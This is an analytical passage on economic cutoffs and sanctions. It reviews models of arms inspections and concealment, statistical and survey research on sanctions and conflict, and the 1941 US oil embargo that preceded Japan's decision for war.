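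An unarmed state can bluff successfully by refusing inspections only if some of the other states that refuse are armed. In the model, an armed state may hide its weapon because the strong state could take an open display as a sign that its leader is reckless enough to share the weapon with terrorists, and attack for that reason. An armed state may also want to avoid sanctions. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice minister who warned visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if they reported that it had nuclear weapons.

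Whether inspections help depends on the cost of arming, adjusted for the chance of success and the military value of the weapon. If arming is expensive enough, the weak state won't try to arm even when inspectors would expose its weakness, and the usual case for inspections holds. If arming is cheap, the weak state will probably try to arm with or without inspections, and opportunistic strong states, at least, would like to know whether it succeeded. Ambiguity can benefit every type of strong state only when the cost is in between.

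A cutoff that makes a weapon harder to build raises the cost of arming. A moderate cutoff might lead a state that would otherwise have armed to bluff instead, building less but refusing inspections more stubbornly. A more severe cutoff might let the sender insist on inspections without giving the target a reason to arm. However, a cutoff may also convince the target that the sender is hostile, which would make a weapon more valuable to it and work against these effects.

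The strong state can try to calm the weak one with a conciliatory message. Both doves and hawks want to send one because it makes the weak state less likely to arm, and hawks would rather attack an unarmed country. The message therefore works only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves. A government that has just imposed a harsh cutoff will probably struggle to convince the weak state that it is a dove.

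### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman argue that states usually refuse arms inspections because inspectors learn too much. A visit to a military base can confirm that it holds no banned weapons, but it can also show an enemy how to attack the base. This risk can lead a state to refuse inspectors even when secrecy is the obstacle to a deal that would save both sides the cost of an arms race.

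A deal therefore requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement. Sometimes no level of monitoring satisfies both.

When a state can rely on its own spies and satellites, only the transparency requirement matters. Slightly simplified, their condition for such a deal is:

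δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. W is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is what the cheater risks losing. S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance. The cheater loses S if the attempt succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and the monitor detects it, which happens with probability τ.

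In this condition, the only punishment for cheating is losing the reward, because a target caught cheating returns to having no deal. If the target doesn't believe it will ever receive the reward, S is effectively zero. Better detection then does not deter cheating, because τ only multiplies S.

If monitoring had no military side effects, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the arming side could allow enough monitoring to make its rival nearly certain to catch any violation. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with the period between the world wars, when the great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of new ones without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so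 limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The United States and the Soviet Union later worked around the problem for intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own soil. The treaty the two countries eventually signed relied on narrower inspections. American officials devised a sensor for one missile factory that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

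These examples suggest that limits are easier to verify when they apply to things that are large, slow to build and unlike anything civilian. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, but the two can be much harder to tell apart in some cases, such as the work inside an AI data centre. One answer is to limit the civilian version too. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles. This would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but it would have meant giving up cars and tractors.

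Inspections are more dangerous for a government that keeps the restricted equipment in the same buildings as its weapons or its leader's bodyguards, because they could expose those secrets too. A neutral inspector could help if both sides trust it to report violations and nothing else.

The three settings Coe and Vaynman study (Iraq after the Gulf War, the interwar powers and the Cold War) include arms races that account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This is good evidence that the problem is common, but not that it was the main obstacle in most failed negotiations. Coe and Vaynman also disagree with Baliga and Sjöström about why Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors when he no longer had banned weapons. They argue that he feared an American-backed coup, while Baliga and Sjöström argue that he was bluffing to deter his enemies.

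### When a state shows what it has

A state that keeps a weapon secret can't use it to deter a rival. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study capabilities that lose much of their value once an opponent learns of them. They argue that states are more likely to reveal such a capability in a long peacetime competition if they could replace it with something similar and doubt that the opponent can counter it effectively.

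Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives examples of both hiding and revealing a capability. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept quiet about it in case the Soviets made their submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did make them quieter, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. In 1983 the United States released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that the Soviet Union was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the ability to intercept such traffic was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

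Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that states can reveal part of a capability and hide the rest, rather than having to choose between the two. A navy can reveal that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the technical details of the missile secret. Green and Long (2017) made a similar point, describing how the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while misleading them about how. Holmes adds that total secrecy can weaken a weapon, because crews who can't practise with it in realistic conditions may use it badly.

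A target under a cutoff may have to choose whether to reveal a substitute for the restricted good. If it reveals that it can make the good at home, the sender may decide that the cutoff has failed and offer better terms. But if its factories still depend on a foreign part, the sender may block that part too. Green and Long's reasoning implies that the target should stay quiet while its substitute is still vulnerable and advertise it once the sender can do little about it. A target's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has found no substitute.

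### What a cutoff changes

A cutoff has two opposing effects in the detection example. It leaves less punishment to threaten, which raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40. It also makes the hidden project more expensive, because the target has to smuggle or improvise. If this adds 4 units to the cost, hiding is worthwhile only when 10(1 − q) − 15q > 4, and the threshold drops to 0.24, so the two effects almost cancel out. Which effect is larger in practice depends on how much the project needs the restricted good. A ban on luxury imports, for example, leaves less punishment to threaten without making a weapons programme any harder.

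A credible offer of relief can restore the deterrent against concealment that was lost when the sanctions were imposed. Suppose lifting the sanctions is worth 15 to the target, and the sender offers to do so in return for compliance but will reimpose them if it finds a hidden project. A target that gets caught now loses 30 in total, and the probability of detection needed to deter concealment falls from 0.40 back to 0.25. If the target sees only an even chance that the sender will keep its word, the offer is worth 7.5 and the threshold falls only to about 0.31. A policy of pure denial offers no relief, so it cannot discourage concealment in this way.

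A cutoff that speeds up substitution may make hidden projects easier to find in its early years and harder to find later. At first, the restricted good can be easier to trace, since every purchase must be licensed or smuggled and intelligence agencies can watch a small number of sellers and routes. If this raises the chance of detection from 0.30 to 0.45, hiding is no longer worthwhile, even at the higher threshold of 0.40. Once the target makes the good itself, however, foreign companies no longer know who is buying the equipment or where it goes.

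A sender that makes sanctions relief depend on inspection gives the target something to lose again and improves detection, because inspectors can look for things that satellites miss. But inspections during a cutoff may also expose the target's stockpiles, its smugglers and the weak points in its domestic production. If the deal collapsed, the sender could use that information to make the next cutoff more effective. A target is more likely to accept inspectors who check only the restricted activity and not its sources of supply, though a sender worried about smuggling will want to know where the equipment came from.

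## What statistical studies and survey experiments find

Formal models can show that a cutoff might lead to war, a hidden project or a settlement, but not how often each happens. Statistical studies compare hundreds of real disputes, and most find that violence is more common after sanctions. However, the violence they record comes mainly from the sender or third countries, so the studies provide less evidence than they seem to about whether a target will respond violently.

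### What the datasets count

Much of this research uses the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which contains 1,412 cases that began between 1945 and 2005. Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, prefers it to newer datasets because it includes threats the sender never carried out, gives the exact start date of most sanctions, and records whether an international organisation backed them. TIES also sorts cases by the issue in dispute. One category covers attempts to deny the target strategic materials, but most of the others concern behaviour the sender wants the target to change.

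The TIES researchers also rated how committed each sender sounded, from weak if a government said it was considering sanctions to strong if it said they would definitely follow. *What Economic Sanctions Signal* (Venteicher 2009) used an earlier version of the dataset, with 888 cases from 1971 to 2000. The sender threatened sanctions without imposing them in 40 per cent of cases, imposed them without a threat in 26 per cent, and did both in 34 per cent.

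The Global Sanctions Data Base covers more recent years and sorts sanctions by type, such as arms, trade and finance. It gives only the year a sanction began, and Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025) point out in *International Sanctions and Internal Conflict* that it doesn't measure how intense a sanction is. This matters for research on cutoffs because severe and mild sanctions can look alike in the data. In the sample that Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2021) drew from it for *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions*, China and Cuba each spent 46 years under sanctions, although Cuba faced an American embargo for most of that time and China became one of the world's largest trading nations.

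Evidence on violence usually comes from data on militarized interstate disputes, which range from incidents at sea to invasions. A finding that sanctions make a dispute more likely could therefore refer to either. Petrescu (2010), in *Rethinking Economic Sanction Success*, used a version of the data with 2,331 disputes between 1816 and 2001, about three-quarters of which lasted less than a year. In one of the milder disputes, a Nicaraguan coastguard vessel boarded four Honduran fishing boats in 1995 and arrested their crews. That year, Uganda also sent troops to its border with Kenya and accused Kenyan soldiers of burning villages.

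The disputes don't usually escalate from threats to the use of force either. Venteicher cites a count for 1816 to 1991 in which 13 per cent began with a threat of force, 38 per cent with a display of force and 49 per cent with its use.

### When the sender turns to force

Supporters of sanctions often argue that they make force unnecessary by showing the sender's resolve. Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, tested this and found the opposite. The probability that someone would use force rose significantly after a sanction, and democracies were especially likely to end up in a militarized dispute after using sanctions. (A statistically significant increase is one that chance is unlikely to explain, and it can be large or small.)

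Their explanation is that sanctions are a poor signal of resolve. An action shows resolve if it would hurt a bluffing government too much for that government to take it. Democratic leaders face pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own country little, so the target concludes that the sender isn't serious and holds out. But the leaders have also committed themselves in public, and voters may punish them for backing down, so the leaders escalate. Mertens cites survey experiments by Caton and Webb (2025) that support part of this account. In those experiments, people particularly wanted their government to impose sanctions when they expected the cost to be low.

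In this explanation, the sender is the one that turns to force. Venteicher's figures better show how often that happens, because he counted only disputes that the sender started. Of 639 cases of imposed sanctions between 1971 and 2000, 183 (about 29 per cent) led to such a dispute within a year.

The share of sanctions followed by a dispute that the sender started fell from 47 per cent in 1971–1989 to 21 per cent in 1990–2000. Governments imposed about ten sanctions a year in the first period and forty in the second, probably including many over issues that nobody would have fought about. Over the same years, the share of militarized disputes that came soon after a sanction rose from 10 to 40 per cent. Venteicher concludes that states had begun to use sanctions as a step before force. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because with four times as many sanctions, more disputes will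 follow one by coincidence.

Two other patterns in Venteicher's data suggest that the sender's determination explains much of the link. Senders that threatened sanctions before imposing them started a dispute in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for those that skipped the threat. He suggests that senders who skip the threat are more determined, and that a threat gives the two sides another chance to communicate. Among senders that made a threat first, none with weak commitment started a dispute, while 27 with moderate commitment and 46 with strong commitment did. A government that cares intensely about an issue is more likely both to impose sanctions and to fight, so it might have fought even if sanctions had not been available.

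### Attacks by other countries

Sanctions may also expose the target to disputes started by states that did not impose them. Peterson and Drury (2011), in *Sanctioning violence*, studied which state started disputes in pairs of states from 1914 to 2000. A state was more likely to start one against a country that another country had sanctioned, particularly if the sanctioning country was a large democracy.

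Peterson and Drury argue that sanctions make violence against the target more acceptable because they show that other countries disapprove of it. *Sanctions, Aid, and Conflict*, a set of university course notes on this research, adds that sanctions weaken the target's economy, which makes it a more attractive victim. Both effects probably matter more for a small country with hostile neighbours than for a great power, which few neighbours would dare to attack even if sanctions had damaged its economy.

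### Does the violence cause the sanctions?

Sanctions can follow violence as well as precede it, and they followed it in the cases of Iraq in 1990 and Russia in 2022. Researchers who estimated the effects in both directions together for 1945 to 2001 found that sanctions between two states make a militarized dispute between them more likely, and that a dispute makes sanctions more likely. This approach helps separate cause from effect, but the researchers counted a dispute the same way whether the sender or the target of the sanctions began it.

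Petrescu asked a different question and reached a more encouraging answer. Among countries that had taken part in a militarized dispute since 1914, she compared how often those then sanctioned for it and those not sanctioned took part in another dispute in the next five years. These were fairly warlike countries, and on average about 76 per cent of them did.

Petrescu found that sanctions in general had no statistically significant effect, but that sanctions imposed by a large country or a large international organisation reduced the probability of another dispute by about 8 percentage points. Sanctions deterred only when the sender's economy was at least 100 times the size of the target's. The United States can meet that condition against many small countries, but no state comes close to meeting it against China.

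Only 30 of the countries in Petrescu's sample came under sanctions. A drop of 8 percentage points therefore means two or three fewer countries in a new dispute, so the result could have been different if a few cases had turned out differently. Petrescu did check whether senders choose targets with a more peaceful recent record, and found no sign that they do.

Petrescu's result is compatible with the finding that sanctions lead to force, because the two kinds of study measure different outcomes. Lektzian and Sprecher examined whether force followed a sanction. Petrescu examined whether the target got into a new dispute with anyone over five years, whether or not the target started it. She did not count renewed fights between the same two opponents. A sender could attack the target soon after imposing sanctions, and the target could still be more cautious later about starting disputes with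 other countries.

Petrescu also looked for the effect of quiet economic pressure. In 258 cases, trade between the United States and a country in a dispute fell by at least half the following year without any official sanction. These falls made no difference to whether the country fought again. She concludes that senders need to express disapproval publicly if they want to deter. But she acknowledges that war damage could have caused some of the falls, and that figures for total trade can hide a cut in one product over which the sender has a monopoly. An input cutoff of this kind, such as a ban on advanced chips, could do great harm to a country even if its total trade hardly changed.

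### Military budgets

A target that expects a fight might spend more on its armed forces. Sanctions also shrink the economy that funds those forces, so the military's share of spending can rise while total spending falls.

Zeng and Dür's *Shock and Awe* examined 166 countries from 1962 to 2015. Earlier research had shown that countries under sanctions reduce their total military spending, but Zeng and Dür found that in the short run these countries devote a larger share of their resources to the military, especially if they are less integrated into world trade. They argue that this can show the sender that the target won't back down and can strengthen the government's hold on power. The extra money may therefore have more to do with keeping soldiers loyal than with preparing an attack.

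Gutmann and colleagues compared sanctioned countries with countries that had only been threatened with sanctions. Countries that attract sanctions often have economic and political problems already, so comparing them with all other countries would exaggerate the damage sanctions do. The data cover 162 countries from 1960 to 2016, of which 76 came under sanctions from the United Nations, the United States or the European Union.

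In the first year of sanctions, economic growth was 2.2 percentage points lower and growth in government spending was 2.7 points lower. Over the years of sanctions, the military's share of government spending was on average 2.7 points higher. A rise of this size would take the average share in the whole sample from about 17.5 to 20.2 per cent. A government that made this change would spend more on its military than it otherwise would have, unless its total budget was at least about 13 per cent smaller.

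The first-year losses that Gutmann and colleagues found are well below that. In a typical case, total military spending might therefore stay steady at first and fall only if the economic damage is severe or builds up over several years. Iran may be an example of severe damage, because Gutmann and colleagues cite research finding that sanctions reduced its military spending.

The causal evidence is clearer for democracies. Their military share rose significantly only from the third year of sanctions, a slower response than Zeng and Dür describe, and the increase peaked at 7.3 percentage points in the tenth year. The share also rose in non-democracies, but it had already followed an unusual path in the three years before sanctions began, so Gutmann and colleagues warn against concluding that sanctions caused the increase. The estimate is therefore weakest for the governments that most often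 face sanctions, since democracies account for only 208 of the 980 years under sanctions in their data.

### When targets answer with their own sanctions

Research on countersanctions is more directly useful because it measures the target's own decisions. Mertens counted a sanction as retaliation if the target imposed it on the sender within 365 days of the sender's own measure. In his main sample of just over 1,000 cases of imposed sanctions, the target retaliated in 73, or about 7 per cent. This method may count some unrelated sanctions as retaliation, because two countries that often quarrel may sanction each other within a year for separate reasons.

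Countersanctions are more likely when the target's economy is large relative to the sender's. Mertens estimates that the chance is 1.0 per cent when the sender's economy is more than 100 times the size of the target's, and 12.2 per cent when it is less than a third of the size. If an international organisation supports the original sanctions, the chance rises only from 1.3 to 1.7 per cent across the same range. Mertens reasons that the target may fear that other members of the organisation will join in if it retaliates, and that it may find it harder to present the sanctions as illegitimate.

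Mertens still found that support from international organisations reduced the risk of retaliation when he used a second model. This model allowed for the possibility that the organisations prefer to support sanctions that are unlikely to provoke retaliation anyway.

One of Mertens's examples is an input cutoff aimed at a superpower. In October 1973 Arab oil producers agreed to cut output by at least 5 per cent a month and threatened a total embargo on countries that helped Israel in the Yom Kippur War. American oil wells were already producing at full capacity, and the price of oil nearly quadrupled within months. The United States responded with energy measures at home and with diplomacy, but imposed no countersanctions. A great power can therefore lose access to a critical input without retaliating, even economically. However, Mertens chose the case to illustrate restraint, so it doesn't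 show how common restraint is.

*Coercive Diplomacy and Economic Sanctions Reciprocity* also uses the TIES data and finds that targets retaliate more often if they are wealthier, less democratic or more dependent on trade with the sender. Mertens also finds that trade-dependent targets retaliate more often. These targets have more to lose from a trade war, but they probably retaliate more because they also have more trade that they can cut off. Dependence on the sender's goods therefore doesn't ensure that a target will accept a cutoff without retaliating.

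Mertens also compared each pair of countries with itself over eleven years to account for long-standing hostility. In years when the sender had sanctions in place without the support of an international organisation, the target was about 3 percentage points more likely to sanction the sender than in other years. Threats the sender never carried out had no such effect. This comparison is better evidence that sanctions cause retaliation, since a permanent rivalry would affect every year equally, but a new crisis could still lead both countries to impose sanctions in the same year.

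### How the target's public reacts

If foreign pressure makes a population rally behind its government, leaders can hold out longer and may find it harder to make concessions. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments.

In 2015 the European Union decided that goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank should carry labels showing their origin. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018), in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, found that the decision made Israelis more supportive of hardline policies and more hostile to Europe. They then ran an experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Respondents were likely to support concessions only in the extreme scenario of a comprehensive boycott by a key ally.

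In two surveys for *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, Frye (2019) found that telling Russians about Western sanctions did not make them rally behind their government, and some groups became less supportive of it. It also lowered respondents' opinion of the countries imposing the sanctions. Respondents reacted more strongly to the reason for the sanctions, Russia's annexation of Crimea, than to the sanctions themselves. An apparent rally against sanctions may therefore be partly a reaction to the dispute that led to them.

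Zarpli (2023), cited by Mertens, shows that people in the target state are less willing to give in when they suspect that the sender has ulterior motives. This is a problem for technology controls, since a government can easily tell its citizens that a foreign power wants to keep their country poor.

Observational evidence is also mixed. Farzanegan and Gutmann review research finding that comprehensive sanctions increased support for Iran's government, even among the moderate opposition. They also cite work finding that threats of sanctions trigger protests against the target's government. Their own study used quarterly data on Iran from 2001 to 2020 and measured the intensity of sanctions from newspaper reports. When sanctions intensified unexpectedly, experts' ratings of the risk of civil disorder and terrorism rose, but their ratings of the risk of civil war fell. Sanctions may therefore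 cause unrest without threatening the government's survival.

A ban on advanced chips would probably affect public opinion differently than a general embargo. Most people never buy such chips and might not notice the loss, so their reaction would depend heavily on what they heard about it. Farzanegan and Gutmann cite research by Hellmeier (2021) showing that autocracies that control the media can use sanctions to mobilise the public. But public anger mainly makes it easier for a leader to refuse concessions, and none of these surveys shows that it pushes a government to use force.

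### Disputes that were already dangerous

Sanctions can appear to raise the risk of conflict even if they have no effect on it. Suppose there are 100 hostile pairs of states, each with a 20 per cent chance of a militarized dispute, and 900 friendly pairs, each with a 2 per cent chance. Governments impose sanctions in 50 of the hostile pairs and 50 of the friendly ones, and the sanctions don't change the chance of a dispute. On average, there will be 11 disputes among the 100 pairs with sanctions (11 per cent) and 27 among the other 900 (3 per cent). Someone who didn't know which pairs were hostile would conclude that sanctions almost quadruple the risk.

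Researchers try to correct for this by comparing pairs of states with similar alliances, trade, military power and political systems. But they can't measure everything that matters, such as a secret intelligence report that convinces a president that a crisis is about to get worse. If that report leads him to impose sanctions and the crisis does get worse, the sanctions will seem to have caused it.

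The threat stage makes the comparison harder. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) found that threats succeed more often when the target expects the sanctions to be costly, so some of the harshest sanctions never appear in the data on imposed ones. The study also found that threats work better, relative to imposed sanctions, when the two countries have close diplomatic ties and the sender is a democracy. Data on imposed sanctions may therefore overrepresent countries with poor relations, which are more likely to fight anyway.

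Venteicher's estimates illustrate this filter. After a threat, the sender had a 21 per cent chance of imposing sanctions if its commitment was weak, 73 per cent if it was moderate and 66 per cent if it was strong. The chance was lower for strong commitment than for moderate because the most committed senders more often got what they wanted from the threat alone.

Even if these problems were corrected perfectly, there would be very few cases in which a great power lost something it critically needed. Mertens's data include 494 cases in which the sender had a smaller economy than the target, and the United States was the target in 161 of them. But few of those senders controlled anything that the United States could not buy elsewhere. The Soviet Union, its main rival for most of the period, was a sender in 28 cases and imposed or threatened sanctions on the United States in only two of them.

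Petrescu's sample includes some great powers, such as Japan and Germany, which faced sanctions in connection with the world wars. When she removed the disputes related to those wars, sanctions appeared to deter later fighting more strongly.

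## Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan in 1941 is the best-documented case of a great power that lost access to an essential import and then attacked the state that had cut it off. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. By 1941 it had well over a million soldiers in China and was not close to winning. It imported more than 90 per cent of its oil, mostly from the United States, which was also the most outspoken opponent of its expansion.

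### From partial controls to a full embargo

In July 1939 the United States gave notice that it would end its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) dates the start of American sanctions to January 1940, when the treaty lapsed. A law passed in July 1940 allowed President Roosevelt to restrict exports that the United States needed for its own defence. That month he banned sales to Japan of high-octane aviation gasoline and some grades of steel and scrap iron. He extended the ban to all scrap iron in September and to iron ore and steel in December. Copper, nickel and other metals followed early in 1941. Japanese steelmakers, who had bought about three-quarters of their imported scrap from the United States, had to draw on stockpiles and run well below capacity.

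Roosevelt was much more careful with oil. A U.S. Department of State document from the period contains a complaint that the ban covered only the very high-grade gasoline that American forces used. Japan kept buying slightly lower grades that a simple process could make fit for aircraft. American sales of refined oil to Japan rose from $23.8 million in 1939 to $35.3 million in 1940, according to figures in Nakagawa (2010), *Japan-U.S. Trade and Rethinking the Point of No Return*, although sales of crude fell.

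Meanwhile Japan looked for substitutes. According to Maechling's *Pearl Harbor 1941*, it cut civilian gasoline use from 6–7 million barrels a year to 1.6 million, and bought enough oil elsewhere to reduce the American share of its imports to about 60 per cent. It also asked the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, for 22 million barrels a year, about five times what it was buying there. The Dutch agreed to 14.5 million, with escape clauses. Further talks broke down in June 1941.

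On 2 July Japan's leaders met before the Emperor and decided to keep negotiating with Washington while extending their control over Thailand and French Indochina, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan already had bases in northern Indochina, and in late July its troops entered the south, within reach of Malaya and the Indies. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar study by former Japanese officers, explains the move partly as a way to frighten the Dutch into selling more oil.

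On 24 July, Roosevelt tried to stop the occupation of Indochina. He told the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, that if Japan withdrew, he would try to get the other powers to treat Indochina as neutral territory, like Switzerland, with its food and raw materials open to Japan. Welles (1941), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)*, recorded Nomura's reply that withdrawing would be very difficult because Japan would lose face. The offer failed, and on 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States.

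Under the freeze, Japanese buyers could still buy oil if they had both an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to pay with frozen dollars. Roosevelt wanted sales to continue in smaller quantities, and described the system as a noose that he could "jerk" now and then. On 1 August, Welles cancelled the existing oil licences for Japan and many other countries (*The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs*, 1941). The new rules still allowed exports of ordinary petroleum products up to pre-war quantities, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *No Oil for Japan* (1941).

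On 11 August the State Department issued new licences for some oil shipments to Japan, but the buyers still needed Treasury permits to pay for them, which officials never granted. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who wanted a complete cutoff, dominated the three-man committee in charge of permissions. Roosevelt was then at a conference off Newfoundland and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, was on holiday, according to Roll in *The Day That Lives in Infamy*.

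When Roosevelt discovered that no oil was moving to Japan, he let the policy stand. The record suggests he may have thought that a reversal would look like a retreat or that war was coming anyway, or he may have needed anti-Japanese colleagues to support his policy in Europe. Britain and the Dutch East Indies had also frozen Japanese assets, so Japan had no other large supplier. Roosevelt had designed the freeze as pressure he could adjust, but within weeks it had become a full embargo that he never formally ordered.

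### How long the oil would last

Maechling puts Japan's oil stockpile at around 54 million barrels, with 29 million of that reserved for the navy, and the country's consumption at over 32 million barrels a year. At that rate, the stockpile would have lasted about 20 months. Japan also made about 3 million barrels of synthetic fuel a year, which would have stretched the supply to about 22 months.

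Other sources give similar estimates. Record estimates that the stockpile would have lasted 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less if Japan began major military operations. According to Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), the American naval attaché in Tokyo collected stockpile estimates of 6 to 10.8 million tons in June 1941. Maechling's 54 million barrels falls within that range, at about 7.7 million tons if a ton is roughly seven barrels. One of the attaché's sources put annual use at about 5 million tons of crude and 0.94 million tons of gasoline. On those figures, Japan had enough oil for one to two years.

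Japanese officials made similar or gloomier estimates. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. In September Teiichi Suzuki, head of the government's Planning Board, warned that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. This is earlier than the simple division implies, but close to the 12-month supply that Maechling gives for the army in August 1941. Suzuki was also pressing for a quick decision, which gave him some reason to choose a pessimistic estimate.

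Japan could not wait until its oil was nearly gone before going to war, because it would need fuel to fight before any captured oil arrived. If it had to fight for a year on stored oil and used no more than in peacetime, it would need 32 million barrels at the start of the war. Japan had 54 million barrels in August 1941, and at the peacetime rate its stockpile would fall below 32 million in about eight months, around April 1942. Fleets burn more fuel in wartime, so the deadline was probably earlier. At the peacetime rate, Japan would have used about a fifth of its stockpile by the time it attacked in December.

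### What American officials expected

Many American officials had long predicted that an oil embargo would lead to war, though not necessarily with the United States. In 1939 the ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, warned that Japan would probably send its fleet to take the Dutch East Indies if it could not get enough oil elsewhere. Roosevelt told Nomura much the same two days before the freeze, when he explained why he had allowed oil exports to Japan for so long. Military planners objected to the freeze for this reason, according to *The Fatal Turn*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the war.

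The fullest State Department account is Bacon's *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, written after the freeze. Bacon recalled that the American public had wanted to stay out of war, and that other oil producers would not join an embargo without an American promise of military help. The armed forces were not ready to fight in two oceans, so the department had tried to gain time. It had worried mainly that Japan would use force against British or Dutch possessions, which might draw in the United States.

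Bacon thought the danger had recently declined. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, so Japan could face attack from all sides if it started a war in the Pacific. She concluded that Japan was "less likely for the time being" to respond to an embargo by promptly moving against the Indies. Japan did wait four months. But the German invasion also tied down the Soviet army, and Maechling argues that this made advancing south look safer to Japan's leaders.

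Some officials were more confident that Japan would not go to war with the United States. On 25 July, the US Army's acting intelligence chief argued in *Sanctions against Japan* (Miles, 1941) that sanctions would not push Japan into any aggression it was not already planning or lead it to declare war on the United States. Acheson later recalled the feeling that no rational Japanese leader could expect an attack on America to end in anything but disaster. Many Japanese leaders did expect to lose a long war, but Acheson was wrong to assume that this would deter them, because they thought the alternatives were worse.

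### The autumn talks and the decision for war

In August the Japanese prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, proposed meeting Roosevelt in person. Washington replied that the two governments would have to settle their main differences first. On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to keep negotiating while they prepared for war, and to make a decision in early October if the talks looked hopeless. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, notes that this wording let supporters of diplomacy and of war each interpret the agreement in their own way.

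The two governments disagreed mainly about China. Admiral Harold Stark, the American navy's chief, told Nomura in September that Japan's troops there were doing the most damage to the talks, according to a cable from Nomura (1941) to Tokyo. In mid-October Konoye urged his war minister, General Hideki Tojo, to "give in for a time" on withdrawal. Tojo refused and Konoye resigned. Tojo replaced him, and the Emperor instructed him to reconsider the whole question.

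Tojo's government made two final offers in November. Under the first, Japan would leave most of China after a peace treaty but keep troops in some areas for about 25 years. Hull rejected this. Under the second, Japan would leave southern Indochina immediately, and the United States would supply oil, help Japan obtain resources from the Indies, and stay out of Japan's dealings with China. Hull thought accepting this would be virtually a surrender.

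American officials also drafted a three-month truce. Japan would withdraw from southern Indochina, and the United States would sell it medical supplies, oil for civilian needs and $600,000 worth of cotton a month. China protested bitterly, and Britain, Australia and the Netherlands also saw the plan as a step towards appeasement. Roosevelt and Hull dropped the plan on 26 November because they thought Japan was unlikely to accept and did not want to damage Chinese morale. Hull instead gave Japan a ten-point reply that again required it to leave China.

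Three days later Konoye, now out of office, asked why Japan could not continue with broken economic relations without going to war. According to *The Decision for War*, another chapter of the Army's history, Tojo answered that this would mean "gradual impoverishment". On 1 December the leaders formally chose war. The fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor on 7 December was already at sea, with orders to turn back if the Americans accepted Japan's terms.

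Japan's need for Dutch oil does not by itself explain why it attacked the United States. The army preferred to begin in Malaya and bypass the Philippines, then an American possession, hoping to delay American entry into the war. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft based in the Philippines could cut the route between Japan and the oilfields.

Russett (1972) writes in *No Clear and Present Danger* that the Japanese were convinced the United States would fight to defend British and Dutch territory, although Roosevelt had never clearly said so. They had noticed American arms deliveries, military talks at Singapore and the joint freeze of Japanese assets. They were probably right, since Roosevelt privately promised Britain armed support in early December.

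### Why Japan chose war

One explanation is that the embargo limited how long Japan could wait before fighting, which fits the condition for preventive war. Japanese leaders' statements to each other strongly support this. In late September, the heads of the army and navy asked for a decision by 15 October because supplies were running down and the best season for landings was approaching. The navy also feared that growing American strength would make its plan extremely hazardous by March 1942.

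However, even without an embargo, American rearmament would have shortened the time in which Japan could fight on relatively favourable terms. The oil shortage was also a reason to negotiate, and Nagano first advised leaving the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with Washington. The shortage made waiting unattractive to both the navy and the army, but they still had to choose between fighting and making concessions.

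According to another explanation, Japan was already committed to expansion and the embargo determined only the timing. The government adopted a programme of expansion into Southeast Asia in 1936. In December 1940 the army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics, and by January 1941 officials were printing currency for use in the region. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had his staff working on the attack on Pearl Harbor that month. Japan's leaders also openly accepted the risk of war in their decision of 2 July, before the freeze.

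This is good evidence that Japan wanted to dominate Southeast Asia, but weaker evidence that it had decided to fight the United States for it. In March 1941 the naval staff had only an extremely rough study of a total war against Britain and America, and the army and navy did not agree on a strategy until mid-August, after the embargo. When the Dutch refused Japan's oil demands in June, Japan moved troops closer to pressure them but did not attack. According to the Japanese study, the embargo took Tokyo completely by surprise. The former officers who wrote it had an obvious interest in portraying Japan as cornered, but the late start on war plans supports their claim.

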